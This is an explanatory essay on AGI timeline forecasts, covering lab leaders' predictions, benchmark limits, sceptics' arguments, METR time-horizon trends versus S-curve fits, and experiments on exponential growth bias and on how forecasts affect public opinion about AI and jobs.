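The people who run AI companies see models before the public does, and some explain the dates they predict. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". According to Sarma and colleagues, he expects AI systems that are good at programming and research to help build better ones. In January 2026 he predicted that within one to two years, models would perform at the level of Nobel Prize winners in several fields.

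"As early as 2026" is the early end of a range, though listeners can easily mistake it for the expected date. Anthropic was more definite in a March 2025 letter to the US government, writing that powerful AI systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". That period is now beginning, so this will be one of the first predictions of its kind that outsiders can check. They may disagree about the result, because a model could win prizes in mathematics and still be unable to run a laboratory.

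Companies are also investing heavily in AI, so they probably believe at least some of their own predictions. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, which received about $500 million over a decade.

Heavy spending on AI doesn't clearly show what companies believe about when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies with the largest investments often make the boldest predictions, so the spending and the predictions aren't independent evidence. A company may also spend because it fears that a competitor will build AGI first. In that case, even a 10% chance of AGI within a few years could justify an enormous investment. The largest technology companies may also have few better places to put their money.

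Experts with similar knowledge also disagree. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta, thinks that today's language models can't reach human-level intelligence. Armstrong and Sotala argue that when experts with the same skills and experience reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions can't come from the skills and experience. Their claim is a little too strong, since one expert may have seen better evidence than another. But outsiders can't use past results to choose between the experts, because nobody has successfully predicted AGI before.

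Lab heads are still worth hearing on what next year's models will do, but much less so on when AGI will arrive.

### "It beats the tests, so it is nearly here"

AI has improved very quickly on tests. Sarma and colleagues cite MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, and by 2024 several models scored over 86%, close to the roughly 90% expected of human experts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scores rose from about 8% for OpenAI's o1 to 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in results published in January 2026. Leading tests often stop being useful within two years because the best models get nearly everything right.

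By 2024, models had almost reached expert level on MMLU, but they couldn't do most experts' jobs. A high score can mislead because the test questions may have been in the training data, so the model has seen the answers, or because developers may have trained the model specifically for that kind of test. Even without these problems, a score may measure only part of what the test's name suggests.

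In one result that Lin cites, PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads scientific papers, answered questions about the biological literature with 85.2% precision (the share of its attempted answers that were correct). Experts with PhD-level training reached 73.8%, even with full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. The result is impressive and probably useful to scientists, but it covers a narrow task and doesn't show that the system could choose a research question, run the experiment or notice faulty equipment.

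Tests also don't measure how well people and AI work together on real projects. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers working on software they already knew took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, although they thought the tools had made them 20% faster. Better models have since replaced the ones in that trial, so the figure probably doesn't describe programmers today. The trial still shows why neither a test score nor a user's impression is a safe measure of practical ability.

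Still, a rise from 8% to 37% on hard questions is some evidence of greater ability, and a sceptic who ignored every test would have no way of noticing if AGI was getting close. High scores would be a much better reason to expect AGI soon if the questions were new or secret, developers hadn't had time to prepare for them, and the tasks resembled a whole job.

### What informed sceptics argue

LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are well-known skeptics of today's AI, and their arguments are stronger than the slogans above. According to Sarma and colleagues, LeCun objects that language models lack an internal model of how the world works, a connection to the senses, and the ability to plan. A child who knocks over a cup learns something about falling objects without reading about it, and can then guess what would happen to a plate. A system that has learned mostly from text may describe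 a plan well but be unable to work out whether it would succeed. Training it on more text won't fix this if the text doesn't contain the knowledge it lacks.

LeCun's argument goes much further than the similar claim that AI "only predicts the next word". He names the abilities he thinks are missing and explains why the current method wouldn't produce them. In 2022 he also proposed a replacement, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which would learn by observing the world and forming abstract descriptions of it, without predicting every token. Other researchers can build it and test whether it does better.

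Marcus is more doubtful about deep learning as a whole, the method of training large neural networks that underlies nearly all of today's AI. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. If the title meant that AI would stop improving, it was badly timed. The better argument is that models remain unreliable in situations unlike those they trained on. Someone who has learned a rule can apply it to an unfamiliar case, but a system that has learned millions of examples instead may fail if the case is unfamiliar enough. More training would then cover more cases but never all of them, and real jobs keep producing new ones.

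Some sceptics add that current AI may be unable to invent whatever has to replace it, which would stall the process Amodei expects. Training data could also become a problem. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2026 and 2032, developers will have used up the good public text written by people. Developers can train models on AI-written text instead, but Fisher and Severini cite research in which models trained this way got worse.

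Supporters of current methods have good replies. For years, larger models with more data have improved roughly as much as researchers predicted, and nobody has shown why this must stop at a particular size. Models can also use search engines, run programs and check their own work, which may make up for some of what they lack. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching what happens when a single training run costs $10 billion or more. The sceptics will have a stronger case if the resulting models still fail on unfamiliar tasks that require an understanding of cause and effect, and the supporters will if the models succeed.

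A researcher can doubt today's methods and still expect human-level AI fairly soon. In October 2024, LeCun said it would take "several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer. A decade from then would be about 2034, which is earlier than the 2042 median from AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers. People who quote LeCun as proof that AGI is a fantasy are mistaking his doubts about language models for a prediction about when AGI will arrive.

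Other sceptics make claims that could be true even if AGI arrives soon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect AI to change the economy slowly because companies, laws and infrastructure take a long time to adapt. Someone can agree with them and still expect AGI within ten years. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer program can't truly understand anything, but this has no bearing on when machines will be able to do people's jobs. As Armstrong and Sotala note, even an AI that behaved exactly like a person wouldn't refute some versions of his argument.

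### Is the disagreement really about history?

Fisher and Severini think much of the dispute is about how technology develops over the long term and only partly about AI systems. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who don't "skeptics", and they divide each group into strong and weak versions. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics also make long-term forecasts but predict less dramatic change, and strong skeptics don't believe anyone can usefully forecast technology that far ahead.

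Fisher and Severini trace these positions to three questions that experiments can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we would recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether new inventions will come faster and faster, keep a steady pace or become rarer. On the last question, they argue that progress accelerates if people have new ideas faster than new obstacles appear, and slows down if obstacles appear faster. One study they cite estimates that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, so the same amount of progress then takes twice as much research. That doesn't show that AI is slowing down, because AI companies have been increasing their computing power much faster than research productivity has been falling.

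People who expect explosive progress and people who doubt it have both made predictions that turned out wrong. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal production, predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a leading critic of such predictions, expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use it. Both men found a pattern in past data and assumed it would continue in the form they preferred.

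Fisher and Severini are right that technical knowledge can't answer all of this. A programmer who says that technology always speeds up and a pensioner who says that inventions always take longer than promised are both relying on a view of history. Neither has an obvious advantage there.

But Fisher and Severini probably underestimate how much of the dispute about AGI is technical. Researchers can test whether a model can plan, learn from experience or handle an unfamiliar problem. History matters more for their main question, which is whether AI will transform society. They also say that anyone who expects AGI soon has to believe in exponential progress, which isn't quite true. Steady progress would be enough if today's systems are already most of the way to AGI. If a crucial idea is missing, even very fast progress on current methods might not be enough.

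## Do people misjudge how fast AI improves?

People tend to underestimate quantities that keep doubling, because they expect growth closer to a straight line. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias and have studied it since the 1970s in forecasts of pollution, savings and epidemics. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a research review, notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics show the bias. If AI's abilities keep doubling, people with this bias could expect advanced AI later than it actually arrives, but researchers disagree about whether the doubling will continue.

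### A worked case

Suppose an AI system can handle software tasks that take a skilled person one hour, up from half an hour four months ago. If the length of the tasks it can handle keeps growing by half an hour every four months, it will handle 4-hour tasks in two years. If that length instead keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 64 hours, or more than a week and a half of full-time work. With a slower doubling time of seven months, it will reach about 11 hours. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months for its time horizons, and newer estimates are nearer four.

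The straight line and the four-month doubling both fit the same two measurements, so an earlier one would help show which is right. The straight line implies that the system could do nothing eight months ago, while doubling implies that it could do 15-minute tasks. METR has data going back to 2019, and an exponential curve fits them much better than a straight line.

People who know about exponential growth can still overestimate it. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* first says that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, but later rounds this to twice a year and concludes that it would grow a million-fold in a decade. Doubling every seven months would give growth of about 145,000-fold, roughly a seventh as much.

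### Meikle's experiments

*Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) examines how exponential growth bias affects views of AI, using two experiments with several hundred Americans. According to the University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, the researchers concluded that this bias leads people to underestimate AI, and that people reject unwelcome implications of fast progress even when they supplied the growth rate themselves.

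The research began with a dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), which describes six studies, all with paid American participants from Mechanical Turk. The figures below come from those studies, which may not exactly match the article's two experiments.

The most direct test of how well people estimate compound growth used savings rather than AI. Meikle asked each of 455 people to guess, without calculating, how much a $1 deposit would be worth after 20 and 40 years at one of six interest rates. At 10% a year, the deposit grows to $6.73 in 20 years, and 61% of the people given that rate guessed too low. At 100% a year, it grows to about $1.05 million in 20 years, and 92% guessed too low, with a median error of about $1.03 million.

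AI time horizons have grown even faster than that. Doubling every seven months means growth of about 228% a year, and doubling every four months means 700%. At 250%, the tested rate closest to the seven-month trend, 98.6% of participants guessed too low. But Meikle's participants had to guess at least 20 years ahead, and errors would be smaller over two or three years.

The University of Kansas account includes an error that illustrates how hard these numbers are to grasp. It quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times becomes "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

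In another study, Meikle asked 213 people in September 2017 when computers would be able to do 12 tasks, or when they had already done them. He counted four of the tasks as done, including beating a professional at poker and scanning legal documents for errors, but the median guesses for those four were 2020 or 2030. This shows that people didn't know what AI could do, but the cause may not have been exponential growth bias. Someone who hadn't heard that the program Libratus had beaten four poker professionals in 2017 would name a later date without misjudging any growth rate.

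In the study most relevant to timelines, participants gave earlier dates than specialists, although Meikle had expected the public to give later ones. He asked each of 388 people one of two questions that researchers had already put to specialists. The median participant gave even odds of machines that can do most human professions by 2040, compared with 2045 for the specialists. For a computer that passes an hour-long Turing test, the participants' year was 2030 and the specialists' was 2040. Meikle didn't have the specialists' individual answers, so he couldn't test whether these differences were due to chance.

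If exponential growth bias strongly shaped people's timelines, their dates should have been later than the specialists', unless the specialists were just as biased. Perhaps most people asked for a year just name one that sounds reasonable, without projecting a growth curve. The bias better explains answers about a measured trend, such as the public's 2037 forecast for 8-hour tasks, though people who expect progress to slow would also give a late date. Nobody in Meikle's six studies answered both the deposit question and a question about AI dates, so the studies can't show that people who do worse on the deposit question give later AI dates.

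### Accepting the rate but not the result

Meikle's second finding comes from an experiment with 802 people. They first chose how intelligent computers are compared with humans, from options such as "humans are one thousand times more intelligent than computers". Then they chose how much more intelligent computers become each year, from 1% to 250%. They saw their two answers projected fifty years ahead and rated their agreement with the result from 1 to 7. For example, someone who chose "one thousand times" and 50% a year saw that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Other participants, assigned at random, answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

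Average agreement was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who had picked a growth rate of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. Meikle attributes the difference to motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach conclusions we want to be true, because people don't want computers to surpass them.

The differences are statistically significant but small, and "reject" is too strong, since both averages are above the midpoint of the scale. Computers overtaking chimpanzees may also be easier to believe. The two groups probably didn't judge the same statements either, because people who think chimpanzees are less intelligent than humans would choose a different starting point, which leads to a different number fifty years later.

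People can also reasonably supply a growth rate and then doubt the result. Someone who picks 50% from a list of five options hasn't claimed that growth will continue at that rate for fifty years. If the result looks absurd, they may decide that the rate was too high, but the survey didn't let them change it. Letting people revise their rate would help distinguish those who correct a premise from those who keep both premises and still reject the conclusion.

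Two further experiments varied how pleasant the predicted outcome was. In one, 639 people rated their agreement with four predictions, including one that machines will be able to do most of today's human tasks by 2060. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the plain predictions, 4.15 for versions that added a benefit, such as freedom to pursue one's passions, and 3.66 for versions that added a harm, such as mass unemployment. Some participants may have accepted the forecast about machines but doubted that unemployment would follow.

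In the other study, 909 people read that computers would either help with or replace a growing number of jobs, then rated a prediction that this would extend to essentially all jobs. They agreed more when the outcome was desirable (4.09) than when it was not (3.48). They agreed less when the growth rate was high, but the high-growth group judged a prediction for 2055 and the slow-growth group judged one for 4516. An event is more likely to happen by 4516 than by 2055, so bias isn't needed to explain this difference. The 2055 date was also miscalculated, because growth of 50% a year from the text's starting figure would cover all 125 million American jobs by about 2038.

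Despite these weaknesses, the experiments suggest that people could understand an explanation of AI progress without accepting its forecast. A reader could learn from a vignette that six doublings turn one hour into 64, get the sum right, and still not believe that machines will do week-long tasks in two years. An experiment has to ask about both the sum and the date, because a researcher who tested only the sum would count this explanation as a success. Asking only for a date would show no change, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the reader had misunderstood the arithmetic or doubted that the trend would last. Describing mass unemployment in the same text could also make people less willing to accept the forecast, so it would be better to test the forecast and the description of unemployment separately.

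### What happened when people learned the arithmetic

The best evidence that a short text can correct the bias comes from the start of the coronavirus pandemic. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies conducted with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

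In the second study, a random half of participants read three sentences saying that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that American coronavirus cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses about the past week curved upwards more than the control group's, but still fell short of the real growth. They also supported social distancing more. However, they had just read about the mistake many people make, so some may have raised their guesses because they could see what the researchers wanted.

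The third study is more convincing because both groups received the same facts about the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time. The control group directly guessed the number of cases 15 days later. The other group first made four intermediate guesses, at three-day intervals, and their final estimates were 173% higher than the control group's. They also showed more support for distancing and a lockdown, and a statistical analysis suggested that their higher estimates explained the added support. The article reports significance tests for support but not the size of the difference, and nobody asked participants again weeks later to see whether the added support lasted.

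The method would be easy to use for AI. A researcher could state the current time horizon and doubling time, then ask people to guess the horizon at four-month intervals over the next two years, instead of asking only for the two-year figure. People would probably give higher final numbers.

It's much less clear that they would believe those numbers or expect AGI sooner. Lammers and colleagues note that earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed, and suggest that theirs worked because the virus was in the news every day and threatened people personally. The policy of keeping people apart also followed fairly directly from a forecast of more infections. A longer time horizon on software tasks doesn't point to AGI as directly, because AGI also requires abilities that those tasks don't measure.

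The two forecasts also cover very different lengths of time. Participants had to assume that doubling would continue for 15 days, whereas an AI forecast may need it to continue for years. The outbreak itself slowed within weeks. The United States had about 200,000 known cases at the end of March, and another month of doubling every three days would have produced about 205 million, well over half the population.

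### Growth that levels off

An epidemic eventually runs out of people to infect, so the total number of cases follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its inflection point, and then flattens. *Intuition and exponential growth*, an article on the bias, notes that exponential models describe such processes only "for some periods of time".

The main objection to extending AI trends is that they may level off, and early measurements can't rule this out. The table compares doubling every four months with an S-shaped curve that never goes above 20 hours.

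| When | Doubling every four months | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months ago | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 8 months ago | 15 minutes | 14.8 minutes |
| 4 months ago | 30 minutes | 29.3 minutes |
| Now | 60 minutes | 57.1 minutes |
| In 8 months | 4 hours | 3.3 hours |
| In 16 months | 16 hours | 8.9 hours |
| In 24 months | 64 hours | 15.2 hours |

Up to now the curves differ by less than 5%, which is far too little to detect with real measurements of AI systems. The S-shaped curve doesn't reach its inflection point for another 17 months, so there would be no sign of a slowdown yet. Two years from now, the exponential curve is four times as high as the S-shaped one. Someone who corrected for exponential growth bias here would be badly wrong if the S-shaped curve were the true one.

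### The S-curve fitted to METR's data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, early February 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. It put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. METR had fitted the same kind of curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

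The S-curve's average squared error was less than a tenth of the error of METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to minimise that error, while METR minimised errors on a logarithmic scale, where being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. When errors are measured in hours, strong models count far more, because a 10% error on a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, which is longer than the entire horizon of a model that manages five minutes. The S-curve's advantage therefore depends mostly on a few recent models, and Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair.

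They also proposed a model in which a system's time horizon is its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning. Companies began training AI systems specifically to reason in steps in 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1. In the model, basic ability and reasoning each follow an S-curve, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026 respectively. When one flattens, the other can keep the time horizon rising, and several such curves in a row look exponential. Growth stops once there are no new breakthroughs. The air-speed record rose like this through several kinds of engine before levelling off at about 3,500 km/h.

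Critics replied quickly. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, said that the models OpenAI and Anthropic released on the day the paper came out were "effectively debunking the paper in real time". Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* showed that the next model did not fall on the fitted curve. It also listed earlier forecasters who expected a trend to flatten too soon, including those who predicted year after year that solar power's growth was about to level off.

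These replies count against the simple S-curve but not the two-part model, whose projections stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026. So neither the models from February nor METR's Mythos result from May could have shown which of those two projections was more accurate. *Position*, a version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", and repeats that the inflection point has passed.

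More recent results don't show a plateau either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's first results with much longer tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR had also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR called the estimate very uncertain. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

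So later AI models have not shown the predicted plateau, at least on tasks a program can check. The two-part model is hard to refute completely, though, because it allows growth to continue if another breakthrough occurs, and its supporters could say one has.

### What exactly is doubling?

The evidence is weaker for work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress on several measures sped up in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but warned that the same may not be true of work that is harder to check.

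Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. He says the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted. His claims could be true even if METR's measurements are correct, because real projects are messier than test tasks.

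Equal multiples may not mean equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

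The choice of scale also matters. On a scale that added one point for each doubling, the same exponential growth would be a straight line, and extending that line would not be a mistake. People who say AI improves "steadily" and those who say it improves "exponentially" may be describing the same results in different units.

### From a growth rate to a date

People who don't know why a trend exists can use Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has so far. Astral Codex Ten counts from 2019 and gets even odds that the trend lasts another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. But the rule counts from the last time the trend changed. If that was the speed-up Epoch AI found in 2024, the trend is about two years old, and the odds are even that it changes again within two years, possibly by accelerating further.

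The system in the worked case now handles one-hour tasks. If the length of task it can handle doubles every four months, it will manage tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours, in two and a half years. If the doubling takes seven months, it will need a little over four years. A straight-line projection gives 111 years, and the S-curve in the table never reaches 167 hours.

Someone who believes that the length of tasks an AI system can finish will keep doubling, but still answers "in a century", has made an arithmetic mistake. Asking them to guess a few intermediate values might correct it. Someone who answers "never" because they expect progress to level off hasn't made that mistake, though they may be wrong about the limit. These answers aren't predictions of when AGI will arrive, because a system that could finish a month-long programming project might still be unable to decide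 which project was worth doing.

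## Does telling people when AI will arrive change their views?

Researchers can try to change people's timelines by giving them a date instead of explaining exponential growth. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tried this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Some participants read that AI would threaten jobs in 2026, and others read that it would do so in 2030 or 2060. An earlier date had little or no effect on how much people worried and no detectable effect on the policies they supported.

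### The experiment

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned participants to four groups, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read a vignette in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each group's vignette gave a different year for the arrival of this "transformative AI". The fourth group, the control, received no timeline information.

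Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation, money for job retraining and more funding for AI research.

The three vignettes made the same prediction for different years, so comparing the 2026 group with the 2060 group isolates the effect of the date. Comparing either group with the control group also captures any effect of the prediction itself, because the control group apparently hadn't just read that AI could replace teachers and nurses.

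### Did people worry more?

The published summaries seem inconsistent about whether shorter timelines increase worry. According to the abstract, reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, but the three vignettes taken together did. The university's longer account reports that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious", but that only the 2060 vignette significantly raised worry.

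All of this can be true at once. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Neither summary gives effect sizes or margins of error, so the percentages here are invented. Suppose that 50% of the control group were worried, compared with 54% of those who read the 2026 vignette, 54% for 2030 and 57% for 2060. With groups of 610, a difference has to reach about 5.6 percentage points to be statistically significant, so only the 2060 group would differ significantly from the control group. The three vignette groups combined would average 55%, which is 5 points above the control group. That difference would also be significant, because the combined group is three times as large and the threshold falls to 4.6 points. The 2026 and 2030 groups would still be slightly more worried than the control group, which may be what the university's account means.

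In this example, the 2060 group is only 3 points more worried than the 2026 group, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. So even if only the 2060 vignette had a significant effect, that wouldn't show that distant dates worry people more than near ones. The 2060 effect may also be due to chance, because when researchers compare three vignettes with a control group and none has any effect, the probability that at least one will look significant can be as high as about 14%.

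ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* describes the worry as about job loss within the next decade. If that is right, the date is an even weaker explanation for the 2060 result, because people who believed the 2060 forecast had less reason to worry about the next ten years than people who believed the 2026 one. Most likely, reading about AI replacing workers made people a little more worried, and the year mattered little.

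### Did they change their dates or their politics?

The results on expected dates are also vague. UC Merced reports that shorter timelines did not "meaningfully alter" when people thought job losses would occur, but also that participants who had read about the rapid development of generative AI predicted automation "somewhat sooner", without saying how many years sooner. Most participants probably didn't adopt the date they read. The vignettes' dates were up to 34 years apart, so adopting them would have put the groups' answers decades apart, which would be a meaningful difference.

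Menon and Zhang asked when machines would take over jobs, not when AI would be capable of doing them, so the answers don't show that participants rejected the dates in the vignette. Someone could fully believe that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 and still expect to keep their own job until 2040. To find out whether people believed the vignette, Menon and Zhang would also have had to ask when such AI would exist.

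According to the abstract, shorter timelines generally did not raise support for job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. The three vignettes together raised concern but did not change policy preferences.

"No effect" here means no effect large enough for the study to detect. With groups of 610 people, a study would usually miss a real difference of 3 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly. Menon and Zhang can therefore rule out a large change in public demand for these policies much more confidently than a small one.

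Menon and Zhang found that groups who read vignettes with different dates gave similar answers. They described Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn" and "remarkably stable", which goes a bit further than a single survey can show. They asked each person only once, after the vignette, so they couldn't see whether anyone's opinion changed, and they acknowledge that the survey can't track changes over time.

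### Why a nearer date was expected to matter

The experiment drew on construal level theory, a social psychology theory that people think about distant events in general terms and near events in concrete detail. Someone told that AI will replace workers in 2060 might think vaguely about "the future of work", while someone told it will happen in 2026 might think about next year's rent. If concrete thoughts make a risk feel more serious, people who read the 2026 vignette should worry more and therefore want the government to do more.

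For this prediction to hold, readers have to believe the date, the nearer date has to make the event feel more concrete, the more concrete event has to worry them more, and the worry has to make a particular policy more attractive. If any of these steps fails, support for the policy stays the same. The experiment mostly measured the final outcome, so it can't show exactly which step failed.

Even the second step is less certain than the theory's popularity suggests. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood ran a large experiment on distance in time, partly because researchers had not yet estimated the theory's individual effects precisely with large samples and analysis plans fixed in advance. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*, tested the theory in four ways, including with distance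 in space and between people. If a nearer date does little to make any event feel more concrete, Menon and Zhang's result isn't specific to AI.

Menon and Zhang also connect their result to earlier research, which found that making people feel closer to a risk doesn't necessarily increase their support for policies to reduce it.

### Why the date may have done so little

Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more credible than claims of imminent disruption. This is plausible, since participants in March 2024 had to accept that software would threaten the jobs of nurses and teachers in under three years, when most of them could see nurses and teachers working as usual. Doubt was also reasonable, because AI researchers' combined forecasts at the time were decades later than 2026. But the experiment didn't test how credible people found expert forecasts, and this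 explanation is based on the 2060 result, which may be due to chance.

People could also have disbelieved the forecast because they disliked its conclusion. In Meikle's experiments, people were reluctant to accept unwelcome forecasts about computers even when they had chosen the growth rate themselves. A forecast from unnamed experts is easier to reject than one based on your own numbers.

Some participants may already have expected AI by the date they were given. Many Americans in the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey expected human-level AI before 2030. For them, a vignette about 2030 would suggest a later arrival than they expected, while for people who expected no such AI this century it would suggest a much earlier one. If the first group became calmer and the second more anxious, the average could stay the same even though people in both groups had changed their minds.

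There is some evidence that prior beliefs matter in this way. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, a survey experiment in the United States and Germany, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) gave some people scientific information about the likely effects of automation on jobs. On average the information made people less concerned, but the effect depended on their prior beliefs about the future. It therefore seems unlikely that views on automation are too fixed for any text to change. Menon and Zhang could have checked whether people's predictions moved in opposite directions by also asking for a date before the vignette, but this would have made the study's purpose easier to guess.

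A single vignette may also be too weak to change people's views. It takes a minute or two to read, and participants had been hearing about ChatGPT for more than a year. Stronger or repeated messages might work better. However, *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) describes three earlier experiments by Zhang in which making people more aware of workplace automation neither reduced opposition to globalization nor increased support for policies to prepare workers for new technology. Those experiments concerned automation in general and took place before ChatGPT. They make it less likely that the later result was due to one badly written vignette, although all of the texts could have been too weak.

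The vignettes may not have felt personally threatening, because they listed professions and many participants would not have found their own on the list. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, report that workers' perceived chance of losing their own jobs to automation has a causal effect on their policy preferences and their plans at work. That is compatible with Menon and Zhang's result if reading a date for AI's arrival hardly changes this perceived chance. Other researchers have tried to make the threat more personal with videos of AI doing a worker's own tasks.

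People may also have accepted the date but seen no reason to change their politics. Someone who opposes a universal basic income because of its cost can expect mass automation in 2030 and still oppose it. Retraining is an even less obvious response to the vignettes, because a worker who expects AI to soon replace software engineers, clerks, teachers and nurses may reasonably wonder what job to retrain for. Believing the 2026 date could therefore make some people less interested in retraining and others more interested.

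This explanation has the most direct support, because the vignettes together raised concern without changing policy preferences. So for at least some people, greater concern did not lead to support for different policies. It seems to have done so in the coronavirus experiments by Lammers and colleagues, where the policy was a more obvious response to the forecast.

### Political statements had a clearer effect

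A larger experiment tested texts that included both a forecast and a policy. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They registered their plans in advance, but the discussion paper has not been peer reviewed.

Participants first answered factual questions and were rewarded for correct answers. One question was about how language models such as ChatGPT work. In the control group, 24% correctly chose prediction techniques over a fixed set of rules or a form of intelligence that copies the human brain. Random guessing among the three options would have produced 33%, so many people seem to have had a misconception rather than simply not knowing. Participants also estimated the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country. Only about 12% came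 within five of the correct number, and most guessed too high, so many people think automation has gone further than it has.

People had opinions about AI even when they didn't know how it works. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24% expected it to increase them. Sixty-four percent wanted politicians to intervene.

The other participants read one of three statements, each three paragraphs long, by a fictitious politician. The table shows each statement's effect relative to the control group, in percentage points.

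| Statement | Forecast | Promised policies | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Higher productivity and new jobs | Promote automation and AI | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | An uncertain mix of gains and losses | Promote the technology and protect workers | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | Worse working conditions and fewer jobs | Protect workers from automation and AI | +6.7 | +12.1 |

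Based on the published significance tests and group sizes, the effects on wanting intervention have a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The pessimistic statement's effect is therefore probably between 4 and 9 points. The optimistic statement's effect could be anywhere from close to zero to 5 points.

The effect on mentions of job losses is larger but harder to interpret. Participants wrote two arguments for or against intervention soon after reading the statement, and an OpenAI language model sorted their answers by topic. Someone who has just read that AI will destroy jobs may repeat the point because it is fresh in their mind, or because they think the researchers want to hear it. The optimistic statement similarly raised use of pro-market arguments by 8.3 points.

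### More demand for policy, but no more petitions

Participants could also choose one of three petitions, each based on one of the statements, and follow a link to sign it on Change.org. In the control group, 45% said they were willing to sign one. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement lowered that share by about 3 percentage points, and reading the pessimistic statement did not raise it.

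The balanced statement therefore increased demand for intervention but made people less willing to sign anything. Perhaps some people who read that a politician would handle the problem saw less need to act themselves. The arguments on both sides may also have made people less sure what to ask for. Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces people's engagement, which may explain why politicians have been slow to campaign on it. Their title states this broadly, given that only two of the three statements produced a clear drop.

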